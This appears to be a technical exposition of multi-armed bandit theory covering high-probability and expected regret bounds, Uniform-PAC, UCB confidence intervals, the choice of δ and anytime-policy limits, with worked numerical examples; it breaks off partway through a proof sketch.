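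### What a regret bound keeps from PAC learning

A high-probability regret bound limits the sum of the gaps over n plays. The table compares it with the other guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the learner produces | What holds with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learning | A rule | The error of the rule is at most ε |
| Arm identification | An arm | The gap of the arm is at most ε |
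| Count of bad plays | An endless run of plays | At most F plays have a gap above ε |
| High-probability regret | n plays | The gaps of the n plays add up to at most B(δ) |

All four use δ in the same way and put the quantifiers in the same order. The algorithm is fixed first, then any distribution in the class is chosen, and only then are the random data drawn. The probability is over the data alone, so the guarantee needs no assumption about which problems are likely.

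PAC learning also requires the same number of examples to suffice for every distribution. Worst-case regret bounds of order √(nK), up to logarithmic factors, are uniform in this sense, but the size of the logarithmic bounds depends on the unknown gaps.

A regret bound does not require a final output, so a policy with low regret may be unable to identify the best arm at the end. The bound also has no tolerance ε. The nearest equivalent is the regret per play, B(δ)/n, which falls as n grows and which the user does not choose. Nor does the bound limit computing time. This hardly matters for UCB1, which only compares K numbers before each play, but it would matter if there were too many options to list.

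### From identification to regret of order n^(2/3)

The simplest way to turn arm identification into a regret bound is to identify an arm within ε of the best and play it for the rest of the n plays. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that identification takes cK ln(1/δ)/ε² plays for some constant c, as with median elimination. Each of these plays loses at most 1, and each later play loses at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

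R̄ₙ ≤ cK ln(1/δ)/ε² + εn

A smaller ε reduces the second term but makes exploration longer. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

ε = (2cK ln(1/δ)/n)^(1/3)

At this value the first term is half the second, and the bound becomes

R̄ₙ ≤ (3/2)(2cK ln(1/δ))^(1/3) n^(2/3)

For ten arms, a million plays and δ = 1%, the naive algorithm's regret bound is smallest at ε = 0.067. The algorithm explores for about 33,600 plays and may then lose up to 67,200 on the others, so the bound is about 101,000. This bound grows as the 2/3 power of the number of plays, as does the worst-case guarantee for explore-then-commit when the gap is unknown.

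This is worse than √n because the method explores for equally long whatever the gaps are. If they are large, most of the exploration is unnecessary. Another algorithm from Even-Dar and colleagues, successive elimination, avoids this. It plays the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is too far below the highest one for chance to explain. With probability at least 1 − δ it finds the best arm itself, after a number of plays of each worse arm i of order

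ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ²

Each of these plays adds Δᵢ to the regret, so arm i contributes only about ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ in total. After that, the policy plays only the best arm and adds no more regret. With δ = 1/n, failures add at most Δmax to the expected regret. A policy that identifies an arm and then commits to it can therefore have expected regret that is logarithmic in n on any fixed problem with a unique best arm.

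### Why low regret can hinder identification

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study policies that recommend an arm J after n plays. They call the gap of this arm, Δ_J, the simple regret, and the sum of the gaps of the n plays the cumulative regret. Cumulative regret matters in a trial on seriously ill patients, since every wrong treatment does harm. For a cosmetic product, they argue, testing comes before the launch, and only the quality of the product sold matters.

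Low cumulative regret does lead to fairly low simple regret. If the policy picks one of its n plays at random and recommends the arm it chose there, then

E[Δ_J] = Rₙ/n

An expected regret of order √(Kn) therefore gives a simple regret of order √(K/n). To bring the simple regret down to r, a policy needs about K/r² plays, on which it loses about K/r in total. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find an arm this close to optimal with a regret of lower order than K/r. The derivation of n^(2/3) counted a loss of one full unit for each of the K/ε² exploratory plays, which gives a much larger total. If the loss from exploration is K/r instead, committing to the recommended arm gives a total regret of about K/r + rn. This is of order √(Kn) when r is about √(K/n), so the worst-case rate is achievable too.

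But a policy designed only to identify the best arm can be much more reliable at doing so. In the running example, with means of 0.6 and 0.4 and n = 10,000, playing each arm 5,000 times leads to the wrong recommendation with probability at most exp(−200), or about 10^−87, but the cumulative regret is 1,000. An optimised policy has an expected regret of about 23, but it plays the worse arm only about 115 times and so estimates that arm's mean far less accurately.

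Bubeck and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that a policy's expected regret is at most a constant times g(n) on every problem with rewards of 0 or 1. Take any three or more such arms whose means are all different and below 1. Then for some ordering of the arms, whatever rule the policy uses for its recommendation,

E[Δ_J] ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D g(n))

where Δ is the smallest positive gap and D is a constant that depends on the problem. If g(n) = ln n, the right-hand side is (Δ/2) n^(−D), so the simple regret falls no faster than a power of n. Under uniform exploration it falls exponentially.

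The proof considers runs in which the best arm gives zero reward every time it is played. For an arm with mean μ, this happens over T plays with probability (1 − μ)^T. A policy with low regret plays such an arm only on the order of ln n times, so the probability is a power of 1/n. On these runs, the observed rewards give no good reason to recommend the best arm. Uniform exploration would play the arm n/K times regardless of its rewards, and the probability that all of those rewards are zero is exponentially small in n/K.

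Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, reach the same conclusion for the probability of naming the wrong arm. They cite a result that this probability is at least of order 1/n for any policy with asymptotically optimal regret, and show that no algorithm with a fixed number of plays is optimal for both regret and identification. Their algorithm has a parameter that shifts it from one goal to the other. These results concern large n, but for small or moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues find that a policy designed for low cumulative regret can make better recommendations than uniform exploration, because it uses more plays to distinguish the leading arms.

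### Why bounds on bad plays and on regret do not imply each other

Dann and colleagues use simple constructions to show that neither a PAC bound on bad plays nor a high-probability regret bound guarantees the other. The table shows these constructions adapted to bandits.

| The policy satisfies | But it may lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on N(ε) for one ε | Regret that grows more slowly than n | It plays an arm with gap ε forever |
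| A high-probability regret bound | Any finite bound on N(ε) | It plays the best arm except on plays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on |

The policy in the second row makes infinitely many bad plays, but only about log₂ n of them in the first n plays. The example is artificial, but UCB1 behaves similarly. The term √(2 ln t/Tᵢ) grows while arm i goes unplayed, so UCB1 plays every arm infinitely often.

The conflict is stronger for expected regret. No policy can have both a finite PAC bound for a small enough ε and sublinear expected regret on all two-armed problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose arm 1 has mean 0.55 and arm 2 has mean 0.5. If the policy has a PAC bound for some ε below 0.05, then there is a number N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it plays arm 2 no more than N times, however long it runs.

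If the mean of arm 2 is instead 0.6, arm 2 is the better arm. Each reward from arm 2 is at least 0.8 times as likely as before, since the probability of a 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of a 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The policy therefore still plays arm 2 at most N times with probability at least (1 − δ) × 0.8^N. On these runs it eventually plays only arm 1, losing 0.05 each time. For N = 100 and δ = 5%, this bound is only about 2 in 10 billion, but it does not shrink as n grows, so the expected regret is linear in n.

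The result applies when δ is fixed and the run never ends. If n is known in advance, a policy can set δ small enough for that n, as successive elimination does with δ = 1/n. To keep expected regret low at every n, a policy must keep checking every arm forever, which is incompatible with a finite PAC bound.

### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee that implies both a PAC bound and a high-probability regret bound. A policy is Uniform-PAC for a given δ if

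P(N(ε) > F(ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ

where F(ε) is polynomial in K, 1/ε and log(1/δ). An ordinary PAC bound fixes ε first and allows a different set of bad runs for each value. Here a single set of runs, with total probability at most δ, contains all the failures. On every other run the limit holds for all ε at once, and the policy does not take ε as an input.

The PAC bound for any particular ε follows immediately. To derive the regret bound, let Nₙ(ε) be the number of plays with a gap above ε among the first n. A play with gap Δᵢ counts towards Nₙ(ε) for every ε from 0 up to Δᵢ, so if no gap exceeds 1,

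R̄ₙ = ∫₀¹ Nₙ(ε) dε

Suppose that F(ε) = C/ε², with C no larger than n. On the good runs, Nₙ(ε) is at most C/ε², and it can never exceed n. The two limits are equal at ε = √(C/n), and integrating the smaller one gives

R̄ₙ ≤ n√(C/n) + ∫ C/ε² dε ≤ 2√(Cn)

where the remaining integral runs from √(C/n) to 1. With C of order K log(1/δ), this has the √(Kn) rate of the best worst-case bounds. The bounds that Dann and colleagues prove contain further logarithms.

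The same formula shows why a PAC bound for a single ε gives only an n^(2/3) regret bound. The PAC bound limits the count to C/ε² for gaps above ε but leaves the trivial limit n for smaller gaps. The integral is then at most εn + C/ε², the same sum as in the derivation from arm identification. Dann and colleagues prove that no better conversion is possible, because a policy may lose the maximum on each of its C/ε² permitted bad plays and ε on every other play.

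A Uniform-PAC policy has to keep learning forever without returning to bad arms forever. The authors achieve this with confidence bounds whose width is of order

√((ln ln m + ln(1/δ))/m)

after m plays of the arm. The width depends on how often the policy has played this arm, not on the total number of plays. It stays constant while the arm goes unplayed, so the policy can abandon a bad arm for good. The bounds hold for all m simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. A union bound that assigns a failure probability proportional to δ/m² to each m would also work, but with ln m in place of ln ln m.

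Dann and colleagues call Uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" for guarantees in reinforcement learning, but it does not cover expected regret. With δ fixed, a Uniform-PAC policy has a finite PAC bound for every ε, so by their impossibility result its expected regret must be linear in n on some problems. On a small fraction of runs, the policy permanently stops playing the best arm after a few poor rewards.

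## Deriving a regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ

Most proofs of high-probability regret bounds have two steps. The first is to define a "good event", on which every estimate is close to the true mean, and show that this event has probability at least 1 − δ. The second is to bound the regret on the good event, which requires no further probabilistic argument. For a UCB policy with 1-sub-Gaussian rewards, the proof takes about a page.

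### The policy and the proof

The policy takes n and δ as inputs and computes

L = ln(2Kn/δ)

It plays each arm once. From then on it plays the arm with the largest index

μ̂ᵢ,ₛ + √(2L/s)

where s is the number of times it has played arm i so far and μ̂ᵢ,ₛ is the average of the first s rewards from that arm. UCB1 has the same form, with ln t in place of L.

The proof starts with a single average. By Hoeffding's inequality with σ = 1, μ̂ᵢ,ₛ is more than √(2L/s) too high with probability at most exp(−L) = δ/(2Kn), and the same holds for too low. Therefore

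P(|μ̂ᵢ,ₛ − μᵢ| > √(2L/s)) ≤ δ/(Kn)

There are K arms and n possible values of s, so there are Kn intervals. By the union bound, the good event, in which every interval contains its arm's true mean, has probability at least 1 − δ.

Now suppose that the good event occurs and that the policy plays a suboptimal arm i after s earlier plays of it. The index of arm i must be at least as large as the index of the best arm, which on the good event is at least μ*. The average of arm i is at most √(2L/s) too high. Hence

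μ* ≤ μ̂ᵢ,ₛ + √(2L/s) ≤ μᵢ + 2√(2L/s)

so Δᵢ ≤ 2√(2L/s), or s ≤ 8L/Δᵢ². This is true of every play of arm i after its first, including the last one, so

Tᵢ(n) ≤ 1 + 8L/Δᵢ²

Multiplying by the gaps and adding up gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R̄ₙ ≤ Σ (8L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ)

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms. Lattimore and Szepesvári set a bound of this kind as an exercise, after using a similar event to bound expected regret.

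### The size of the bound

For two arms with a gap of 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, L is 15.2. The policy then plays the worse arm at most 487 times, and its pseudo-regret is at most about 244, out of a possible 5,000. For δ = 0.01%, L is 19.8 and the bound is about 317. Dividing δ by 100 adds only 73.7 to the bound, as does multiplying n by 100, because L depends on n and δ only through n/δ.

A typical run has much lower regret than this. If each arm's average equalled its true mean, the two indices would balance after about 99 plays of the worse arm, for a regret of 49. The proof must also cover the least favourable run within the good event, where the worse arm's average is a full interval width too high and the best arm's is a full width too low.

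A more careful choice of event reduces the bound a little. The index of the best arm has to stay above μ* at every count, but a worse arm needs checking at only one count, the smallest whole number u that is at least 8L/Δᵢ². If the index of arm i is below μ* after u plays, the policy never plays that arm again. Lattimore and Szepesvári use this event, and *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) applies it to any sequence of confidence intervals. This event involves n + K − 1 one-sided errors instead of 2Kn, so L can be ln((n + K − 1)/δ). In the example with δ = 1%, the bound falls from 244 to 222.

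### Why the intervals must hold for every number of plays

The derivation requires n intervals per arm, even though each run ends with a single count for each arm, because that count depends on the rewards.

Suppose that an arm pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. A policy plays it once, stops if the reward is −1, and otherwise plays it once more. The final average reward is −1 half of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore −0.25, although each reward has mean zero. Bandit policies similarly stop playing an arm when its results look poor.

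An exercise by Lattimore and Szepesvári shows that an interval that is reliable at each fixed count can be certain to fail at a count chosen by looking at the data. Suppose someone draws standard normal rewards and stops as soon as the average of the s rewards so far exceeds √(2 ln(1/δ)/s). At any count fixed in advance, the average exceeds this threshold with probability at most δ. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages stray over an endless sequence, the average exceeds the threshold at some count with probability 1.

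The union bound avoids the problem because it covers only counts fixed in advance. We can treat the n rewards for each arm as if they were drawn before the run and put in a stack, with the policy taking the top reward each time it plays the arm. The average of the first s rewards in a stack does not depend on the policy, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The policy only determines which of these averages are used, so if all Kn intervals are correct, every interval it uses is correct.

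The mistake is easy to make. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) names three earlier papers that contain it because they do not account for this dependence.

### Intervals that do not depend on n

The union bound over n counts makes L depend on n, so the policy must know the horizon n and the regret bound grows with n. One remedy is to give the interval at count s a failure probability of δ/(Ks(s + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ/K over all s, for any horizon, and ln(2Ks(s + 1)/δ) replaces L.

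Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain narrower intervals by avoiding the union bound over counts altogether. Let Sₛ be the sum of the first s rewards from one arm, minus s times its mean. For any fixed number λ, define

Mₛ(λ) = exp(λSₛ − λ²s/2)

This quantity starts at 1. By the sub-Gaussian condition, its expected value after the next reward is never higher than its current value. The same is true of its average over values of λ drawn from a standard normal distribution, which works out as

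Mₛ = exp(Sₛ²/(2(1 + s))) / √(1 + s)

Consider stopping the first time Mₛ reaches 1/δ. The expected value at that time is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Rearranging, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Sₛ| ≤ √((1 + s)(ln(1 + s) + 2 ln(1/δ))) for every s

One application of Markov's inequality thus covers all counts. Dividing by s, and using δ/K for each arm, gives confidence intervals for a UCB policy that does not require n as an input. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The policy can still play a suboptimal arm only while the interval width is at least half the gap. The table shows the resulting bounds for two arms with a gap of 0.5.

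| Intervals | Horizon n | δ = 1% | δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over counts | 10,000 | 244 | 317 |
| Union bound over counts | 1,000,000 | 317 | 391 |
| All counts at once | Any | 130 | 208 |

The figures in the last row come from solving the inequality for s numerically. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a slightly wider interval and simplify the result to

R̄ₙ ≤ Σ (3Δᵢ + (16/Δᵢ) ln(2K/(Δᵢδ)))

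which gives 215 and 363. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01%, their published formula is therefore weaker than the union bound, although the intervals behind it are better.

These bounds do not contain n, but they are consistent with the Lai–Robbins theorem because that theorem is about expected regret. As with explore-then-commit, the losses that grow with n can all occur in the fraction δ of bad runs.

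*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the same work, notes that other methods for building such intervals replace the logarithm of the number of plays with its iterated logarithm. The Uniform-PAC intervals do this. The law of the iterated logarithm rules out any slower growth, which limits how narrow such intervals can be.

### A bound without the gaps

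The good event also gives a bound that stays useful when the gaps are small. The proof above showed that a play of arm i after s earlier plays loses at most 2√(2L/s). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states the general lemma that, while the confidence intervals hold, an optimistic choice loses at most the full width of its interval.

Adding up these losses bounds the regret. The sum of 1/√s for s from 1 to m is at most 2√m, so the plays of arm i after the first lose at most 4√(2L Tᵢ(n)) in total. The counts Tᵢ(n) add up to n, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal to n/K. Hence, on the good event,

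R̄ₙ ≤ 4√(2KnL) + Σ Δᵢ

This is of order √(KnL), which is within a factor of about √L of the best possible worst-case rate.

For two arms, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the first term is 3,119, but a direct calculation gives a smaller bound. The pseudo-regret is at most nΔ under any policy, and at most 8L/Δ + Δ on the good event. The smaller of these two bounds is largest at a gap of 0.11, where it is about 1,103.

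The gap-dependent and gap-free bounds hold on the same good event, so using the smaller one does not increase the failure probability. Both also hold at every earlier play t on the same run, with √t in place of √n in the gap-free bound. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) uses this property to combine several bandit algorithms, since its method requires each algorithm's regret bound to hold throughout the run.

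### Adding the noise for realised regret

Realised regret is pseudo-regret minus the noise Nₙ, so it is larger when the rewards fall short of their means. The process used for the time-uniform intervals bounds this shortfall as well, because each reward has 1-sub-Gaussian noise whichever arm the policy chooses. For a fixed n and any failure probability δ′,

P(−Nₙ ≥ √(2n ln(1/δ′))) ≤ δ′

A bound on realised regret therefore needs the extra term √(2n ln(1/δ′)), and its total failure probability is δ + δ′. In the example, allowing 0.5% for the intervals and 0.5% for the noise keeps the total at 1%. The pseudo-regret is then at most 255 and the noise adds at most 326, so the realised regret is at most about 580.

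After a million plays, the noise term is 3,255, about ten times the bound on pseudo-regret. Adding the noise term doesn't change the order of the gap-free bound, which already grows like √n.

### Which steps apply to other problems

Only the first half of the proof, which shows that the intervals hold, depends on the type of reward. The limit on the number of plays then follows from the policy's rule and some algebra, so proving a bound for a different kind of reward mostly requires finding suitable intervals. For example, *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026), which studies a different notion of regret, uses intervals of width proportional to √(μᵢ ln n/s). It applies the same union bound over arms and counts, and its good event fails with probability at most 3K/n².

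Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, turns this observation into a theorem. It assumes that, for each arm, an interval of width

√(2σᵢ² ln(1/δ)/s) + c ln(1/δ)/s

holds at all counts up to n with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1/(Kn), it concludes that expected regret is logarithmic in n. The second term in the width allows for intervals based on estimated variances. Krishnamurthy also sketches applications to linear bandits with finitely many arms and to rewards with heavy tails.

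The theorem is correct, but its published proof has a gap. The published proof shows that once the policy has played arm i often enough, it plays the arm again only if the average of either arm i or the best arm is off by at least Δᵢ/4. It then states that the good event rules out both errors. But the good event does not rule out an error this large for the best arm if the policy has played that arm only a few times, because its confidence interval is still much wider than Δᵢ/4. The proof above closes the gap by using the best arm's index, which is at least μ* on the good event even if the arm's average is far too low.

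This repair also improves the constant. Krishnamurthy's proof allows 128σᵢ² ln(1/δ)/Δᵢ² plays of arm i when c = 0, while comparing the indices directly lowers this to 8σᵢ² ln(1/δ)/Δᵢ². In the example with L = 15.2, a constant of 128 would allow 7,783 of the 10,000 plays to go to the worse arm.

The theorem assumes that the intervals hold at all counts, so anyone applying it still has to prove that they do. Krishnamurthy excludes gap-free bounds, adversarial rewards and contextual bandits, in which the best arm depends on information that changes from play to play. Adding up interval widths on the same good event, as above, does give a gap-free bound. Even where the proof works, optimism may not be the best approach. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that when playing one arm also gives information about others, an optimistic policy can miss opportunities to learn efficiently and have unnecessarily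 high regret.

### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector x of d known numbers, such as the features of an advertisement, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ*⟩ with an unknown vector θ*. Playing an arm gives information about θ* and hence about all arms that share its features. An ordinary K-armed bandit is the special case in which arm i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

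Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replace the separate intervals by one confidence region for θ*. Let x₁, …, xₜ be the arms played so far, and define the matrix

Vₜ = aI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and a > 0 is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. Let θ̂ₜ be the regularised least-squares estimate of θ*, and let r be a known upper limit on the length of θ*. If the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, then with probability at least 1 − δ, θ* satisfies

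‖θ̂ₜ − θ*‖_Vₜ ≤ √(2 ln(√(det Vₜ/aᵈ)/δ)) + r√a

for every t at once, where ‖u‖_V means √(uᵀVu). The vectors that satisfy this inequality when put in place of θ* form an ellipsoid centred on the least-squares estimate θ̂ₜ. It is narrow in directions that the policy has explored thoroughly and wide in the others. The proof is the d-dimensional version of the averaging over λ above, and the determinant takes the place of 1 + s.

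The ellipsoid gives a confidence interval for each arm x, with half-width equal to the right-hand side of the inequality times √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). In the K-armed case, this square root equals 1/√(a + s) for an arm played s times, so it corresponds to 1/√s.

The policy considers every arm together with every θ in the ellipsoid and plays the arm from the pair with the highest predicted reward. On the good event this prediction is at least the mean of the best arm, so each play again loses at most twice the half-width. For arms of bounded length, the squares of the factors √(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x) add up to only order d ln n over the run. The total regret is therefore of order

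√(dn ln n) (√(d ln n) + √ln(1/δ))

For fixed δ this is d√n ln n. The number of arms does not appear and may be infinite, in which case a union bound over separate arms would fail. The policy may be slow to compute because it has to search over arms and vectors together, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that repeating this search only about ln n times keeps nearly the same regret bound.

### The runs on which an interval fails

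When an interval fails, the proof gives no better bound than the largest possible regret, which is 5,000 in the example with two arms.

A failure can cause this much regret. In the version with fixed L, an arm's index changes only when the policy plays that arm. Suppose rewards are normal with variance 1, δ is 1%, and the first reward from the best arm is 6 below its mean. The interval width after one play is 5.5, so the best arm's index is about 0.5 below its mean, which is roughly the mean of the worse arm. The worse arm's index will probably stay above this level, in which case the policy never returns to the best arm and its regret is nearly 5,000. UCB1 would eventually return to the best arm.

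A first reward this low occurs about once in a billion runs, far below the allowed failure rate of δ = 1%. Many other failures are harmless, such as when the worse arm's average is too low. The union bound also counts overlapping failures separately. So δ can be much larger than the true frequency of large losses, and we can't tell from the proof by how much.

Ordinary simulations also cannot show how often the bound fails. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues test their policies with δ = 0.01% and repeat each experiment ten times. Even if the bound failed as often as δ allows, the chance of seeing a failure in those ten runs would be at most 0.1%.

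## Choosing δ as a function of the number of plays

Theorists who want a bound on expected regret usually set δ = n^(−c) for a constant c, often 1 or 2. A failed run costs at most nΔmax, so by the conversion inequality failures add at most

δnΔmax = n^(1−c) Δmax

to the expected regret. With c = 1 this is the cost of a single play of the worst arm. With c above 1 it vanishes as n grows. The price is a larger bound on the good runs, but that bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ) = c ln n. The bound for the UCB policy already contains ln n, so a larger c changes only the constant in front of it.

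The table applies this to that policy, which uses L = ln(2Kn/δ), for two arms with a gap of 0.5 and n = 10,000. The typical regret is the regret at which the two arms' indices are equal if each arm's average equals its true mean.

| c | δ | Typical regret | Bound on good runs | Failures add at most | Bound on expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 49 | 244 | 50 | 294 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 62 | 317 | 0.5 | 318 |
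| 2 | 0.000001% | 87 | 465 | 0.00005 | 465 |

Here, c = 1/2 gives the lowest bound on expected regret, but this changes as n grows. After a million plays, the bound is 854 for c = 1/2, including up to 500 from failures, compared with 465 for c = 1 and 686 for c = 2.

Minimising (8/Δ) ln(1/δ) + δnΔ over δ gives the best choice for two arms:

δ = 8/(nΔ²)

The best δ is 0.32% in the example, which lowers the bound to 278. It is proportional to 1/n, which is the reason for taking c = 1, but the constant depends on the unknown gap. For a worst-case bound of order √n, c = 1/2 is enough, because failures then add at most √n Δmax.

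### The error of one interval and the error of a whole run

Some texts use δ for the probability that a single confidence interval fails, and others for the probability that anything goes wrong during the run. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook version of UCB has the index

μ̂ᵢ,ₛ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/s)

Here δ is the error probability of one interval at a fixed count s. The best arm has up to n such intervals, so the probability that its index ever drops below its mean is at most nδ. Lattimore and Szepesvári set δ = 1/n², which makes this probability at most 1/n. Their policy with c = 2 is therefore nearly the same as the policy in the table with c = 1. At n = 10,000, the logarithms are 18.4 and 19.8, respectively.

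*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses δ in the other sense. Its UCB policy takes both n and δ as inputs and puts ln(n²/δ) in the index. With 1-sub-Gaussian rewards, each confidence interval then fails with probability at most δ/n². If K ≤ n, there are at most n² intervals, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The table compares the conventions.

| Policy | Logarithm in the index | Error of one interval | Error of the whole run, at most |
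|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | ln(1/δ) | δ | (n + K − 1)δ |
| *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* | ln(n²/δ) | δ/n² | δ |
| UCB policy derived above | ln(2Kn/δ) | δ/(2Kn) | δ |

Mixing up the two can destroy the guarantee. Suppose a user wants 99% reliability over 10,000 plays of two arms and puts δ = 1% into the first formula. The union bound on the probability of an error during the run is then about 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The correct value is 1% divided by 10,001, or about one in a million, which raises the logarithm from 4.6 to 13.8.

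The union bound is cautious, however, and a policy can have low expected regret with less reliable intervals. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, discuss versions of UCB1 with the exploration term √(ρ ln t/s). For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds each interval's error probability by t^(−2ρ). UCB1 uses ρ = 2, which gives t⁻⁴. Expected regret is logarithmic for every ρ above 1/2, but for ρ below 1/2 it grows like a power of n on some problems. An error probability slightly smaller than 1/t is therefore enough for logarithmic expected regret. In simulations of up to 10⁸ plays, Salomon and Audibert find that values of ρ between 0.2 and 0.5 generally do better than 0.5, because the power of n is still too small to matter.

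### Setting δ by the stakes

Choosing δ = 1/n makes the contribution of failures to expected regret negligible. It is a poor safety standard, because it doesn't depend on how much harm a failure does. A trial with 200 patients would get δ = 0.5%, while a website with ten million visitors would get δ = 0.00001%.

A user who can assign a penalty H to a failed run, in the same units as regret, can replace nΔ with H in the minimisation above. The best choice is then δ = 8/(ΔH). If H is ten times larger, the best δ is ten times smaller, and the bound on good runs rises by (8/Δ) ln 10, or about 37 in the example with a gap of 0.5.

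The choice of δ also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a company uses the policy on 1,000 separate problems and wants a 99% chance that none of the runs fails. By the union bound, δ = 0.001% is small enough, and the bound for each run is 354 at n = 10,000.

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, warn that UCB policies with logarithmic expected regret "might not be suitable for a risk-averse decision maker". Exploring more reduces the risk of high regret on only some problems. Salomon and Audibert simulated each policy 100,000 times and compared the upper quantiles of the regret. Raising the exploration parameter ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 could reduce these quantiles a lot on difficult problems, where the best arm's reward is sometimes below the second-best arm's mean. On easy problems, where a few plays reveal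 the best arm, the same change increased them considerably.

### PAC-UCB

A user who sets δ = 1/n has to know n in advance, which is often impossible. Salomon and Audibert give the example of tree search, where a program runs a bandit policy at every node and the number of visits to each node is unknown when the search starts.

One way to do without n is to let the exploration term depend only on how often the policy has played the arm. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments*, call the resulting policy PAC-UCB. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index of an arm after s plays is

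μ̂ₛ + √(2VₛEₛ/s) + 3Eₛ/s

where Vₛ is the variance of the s rewards observed so far. A typical choice of Eₛ is

Eₛ = ln(Ks²/δ)

or 2 if that is larger. Any power of s above 1 would also work, apart from a constant.

The interval at count s fails with probability at most 3 exp(−Eₛ), which is proportional to δ/s². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the total error probability stays below δ however long the algorithm runs. The first six counts need no error allowance because Eₛ is at least 2, which makes the last term of the index at least 1, so the index cannot fall below the arm's mean.

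Let σᵢ² be the variance of arm i's rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy plays each suboptimal arm i at most uᵢ times, where uᵢ is the smallest whole number u that satisfies

u/E_u > 8σᵢ²/Δᵢ² + 26/(3Δᵢ)

The number of plays n does not appear. In the running example, with means of 0.6 and 0.4, the right-hand side is 91.3. At δ = 1%, the policy plays the worse arm at most about 1,860 times and its pseudo-regret is at most 372, however long it runs. At δ = 0.01%, the pseudo-regret is at most 464. *Use of variance estimation in the multi-armed bandit problem*, which analyses an early version of the policy, also proves a bound that is independent of n and linear in ln(1/δ).

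The remaining runs are the problem. Like the UCB policy with a fixed L, PAC-UCB may abandon the best arm for good after enough poor rewards, and it then loses at least the smallest gap on every later play. Audibert and colleagues bound the expected regret by

Rₙ ≤ (1 − δ) Σ uᵢΔᵢ + δn

and state that on some problems the regret really is of order n with probability of order δ. No bound that is essentially better can therefore hold in general. With a gap of 0.2 and δ = 1%, failures can add up to 0.002 per play, which exceeds the bound of 372 on the good runs after 186,000 plays.

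A δ of order 1/n removes the linear term but brings n back into the policy. For this case, the three authors take Eₛ = ln(Kn(s + 1)) and prove that each suboptimal arm gets at most

1 + (8σᵢ²/Δᵢ² + 26/(3Δᵢ)) ln(Kn²)

plays, except with probability 4 ln(n/7)/n. The expected regret is at most

Σ (24σᵢ²/Δᵢ + 30) ln(n/3)

In the running example with n = 10,000, the pseudo-regret is at most 349 with a failure probability of 0.29%, and the expected regret is at most 477.

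The paper's introduction describes this failure probability as order 1/n, but the theorem has an extra logarithm. It appears because the errors are proportional to 1/(s + 1), and their sum grows like ln n. The earlier choice, Eₛ = ln(Ks²/δ) with δ = 1/n, achieves a failure probability of 1/n. It gives a bound of 464 with a failure probability of 0.01%.

### Why anytime policies cannot match this in general

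UCB-H is a simpler policy with the same kind of guarantee. It replaces ln t with ln n in UCB1, so the two policies differ mainly at the beginning. At play 10 of 10,000, the exploration term of UCB-H is twice that of UCB1 for an arm with the same number of plays, and at the last play the two terms are equal.

For any β, the regret of UCB-H is at most C ln n/Δ except with probability of order n^(−β), where Δ is the smallest positive gap and C depends on β. For UCB1, the proven failure probability is only of order 1/(ln n)³. Audibert and colleagues conjectured in 2007 that no policy could match the 1/n guarantee without knowing n.

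Salomon and Audibert proved this conjecture. Let f(n) be any function that grows faster than every power of ln n, such as n itself. For every anytime policy, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and a unique best arm on which no constants C and C′ satisfy

P(R̂ₙ ≥ C ln n/Δ) ≤ C′/f(n) for every n ≥ 2

The constants may even depend on the problem. The theorem uses a form of realised regret that compares against the best arm's actual rewards rather than its mean. The proof counts plays of a worse arm, so it also applies to pseudo-regret.

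The argument is easiest to follow in an example from their paper. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in problem A and 3/4 in problem B, and otherwise gives 0. Arm 2 always gives 1/2, so it is the better arm in problem A and the worse one in problem B. The policy may even know that these are the only two possibilities.

1. Suppose that, for every N, the policy plays arm 1 at most C ln N times in the first N plays of problem A, except with probability C′/f(N).
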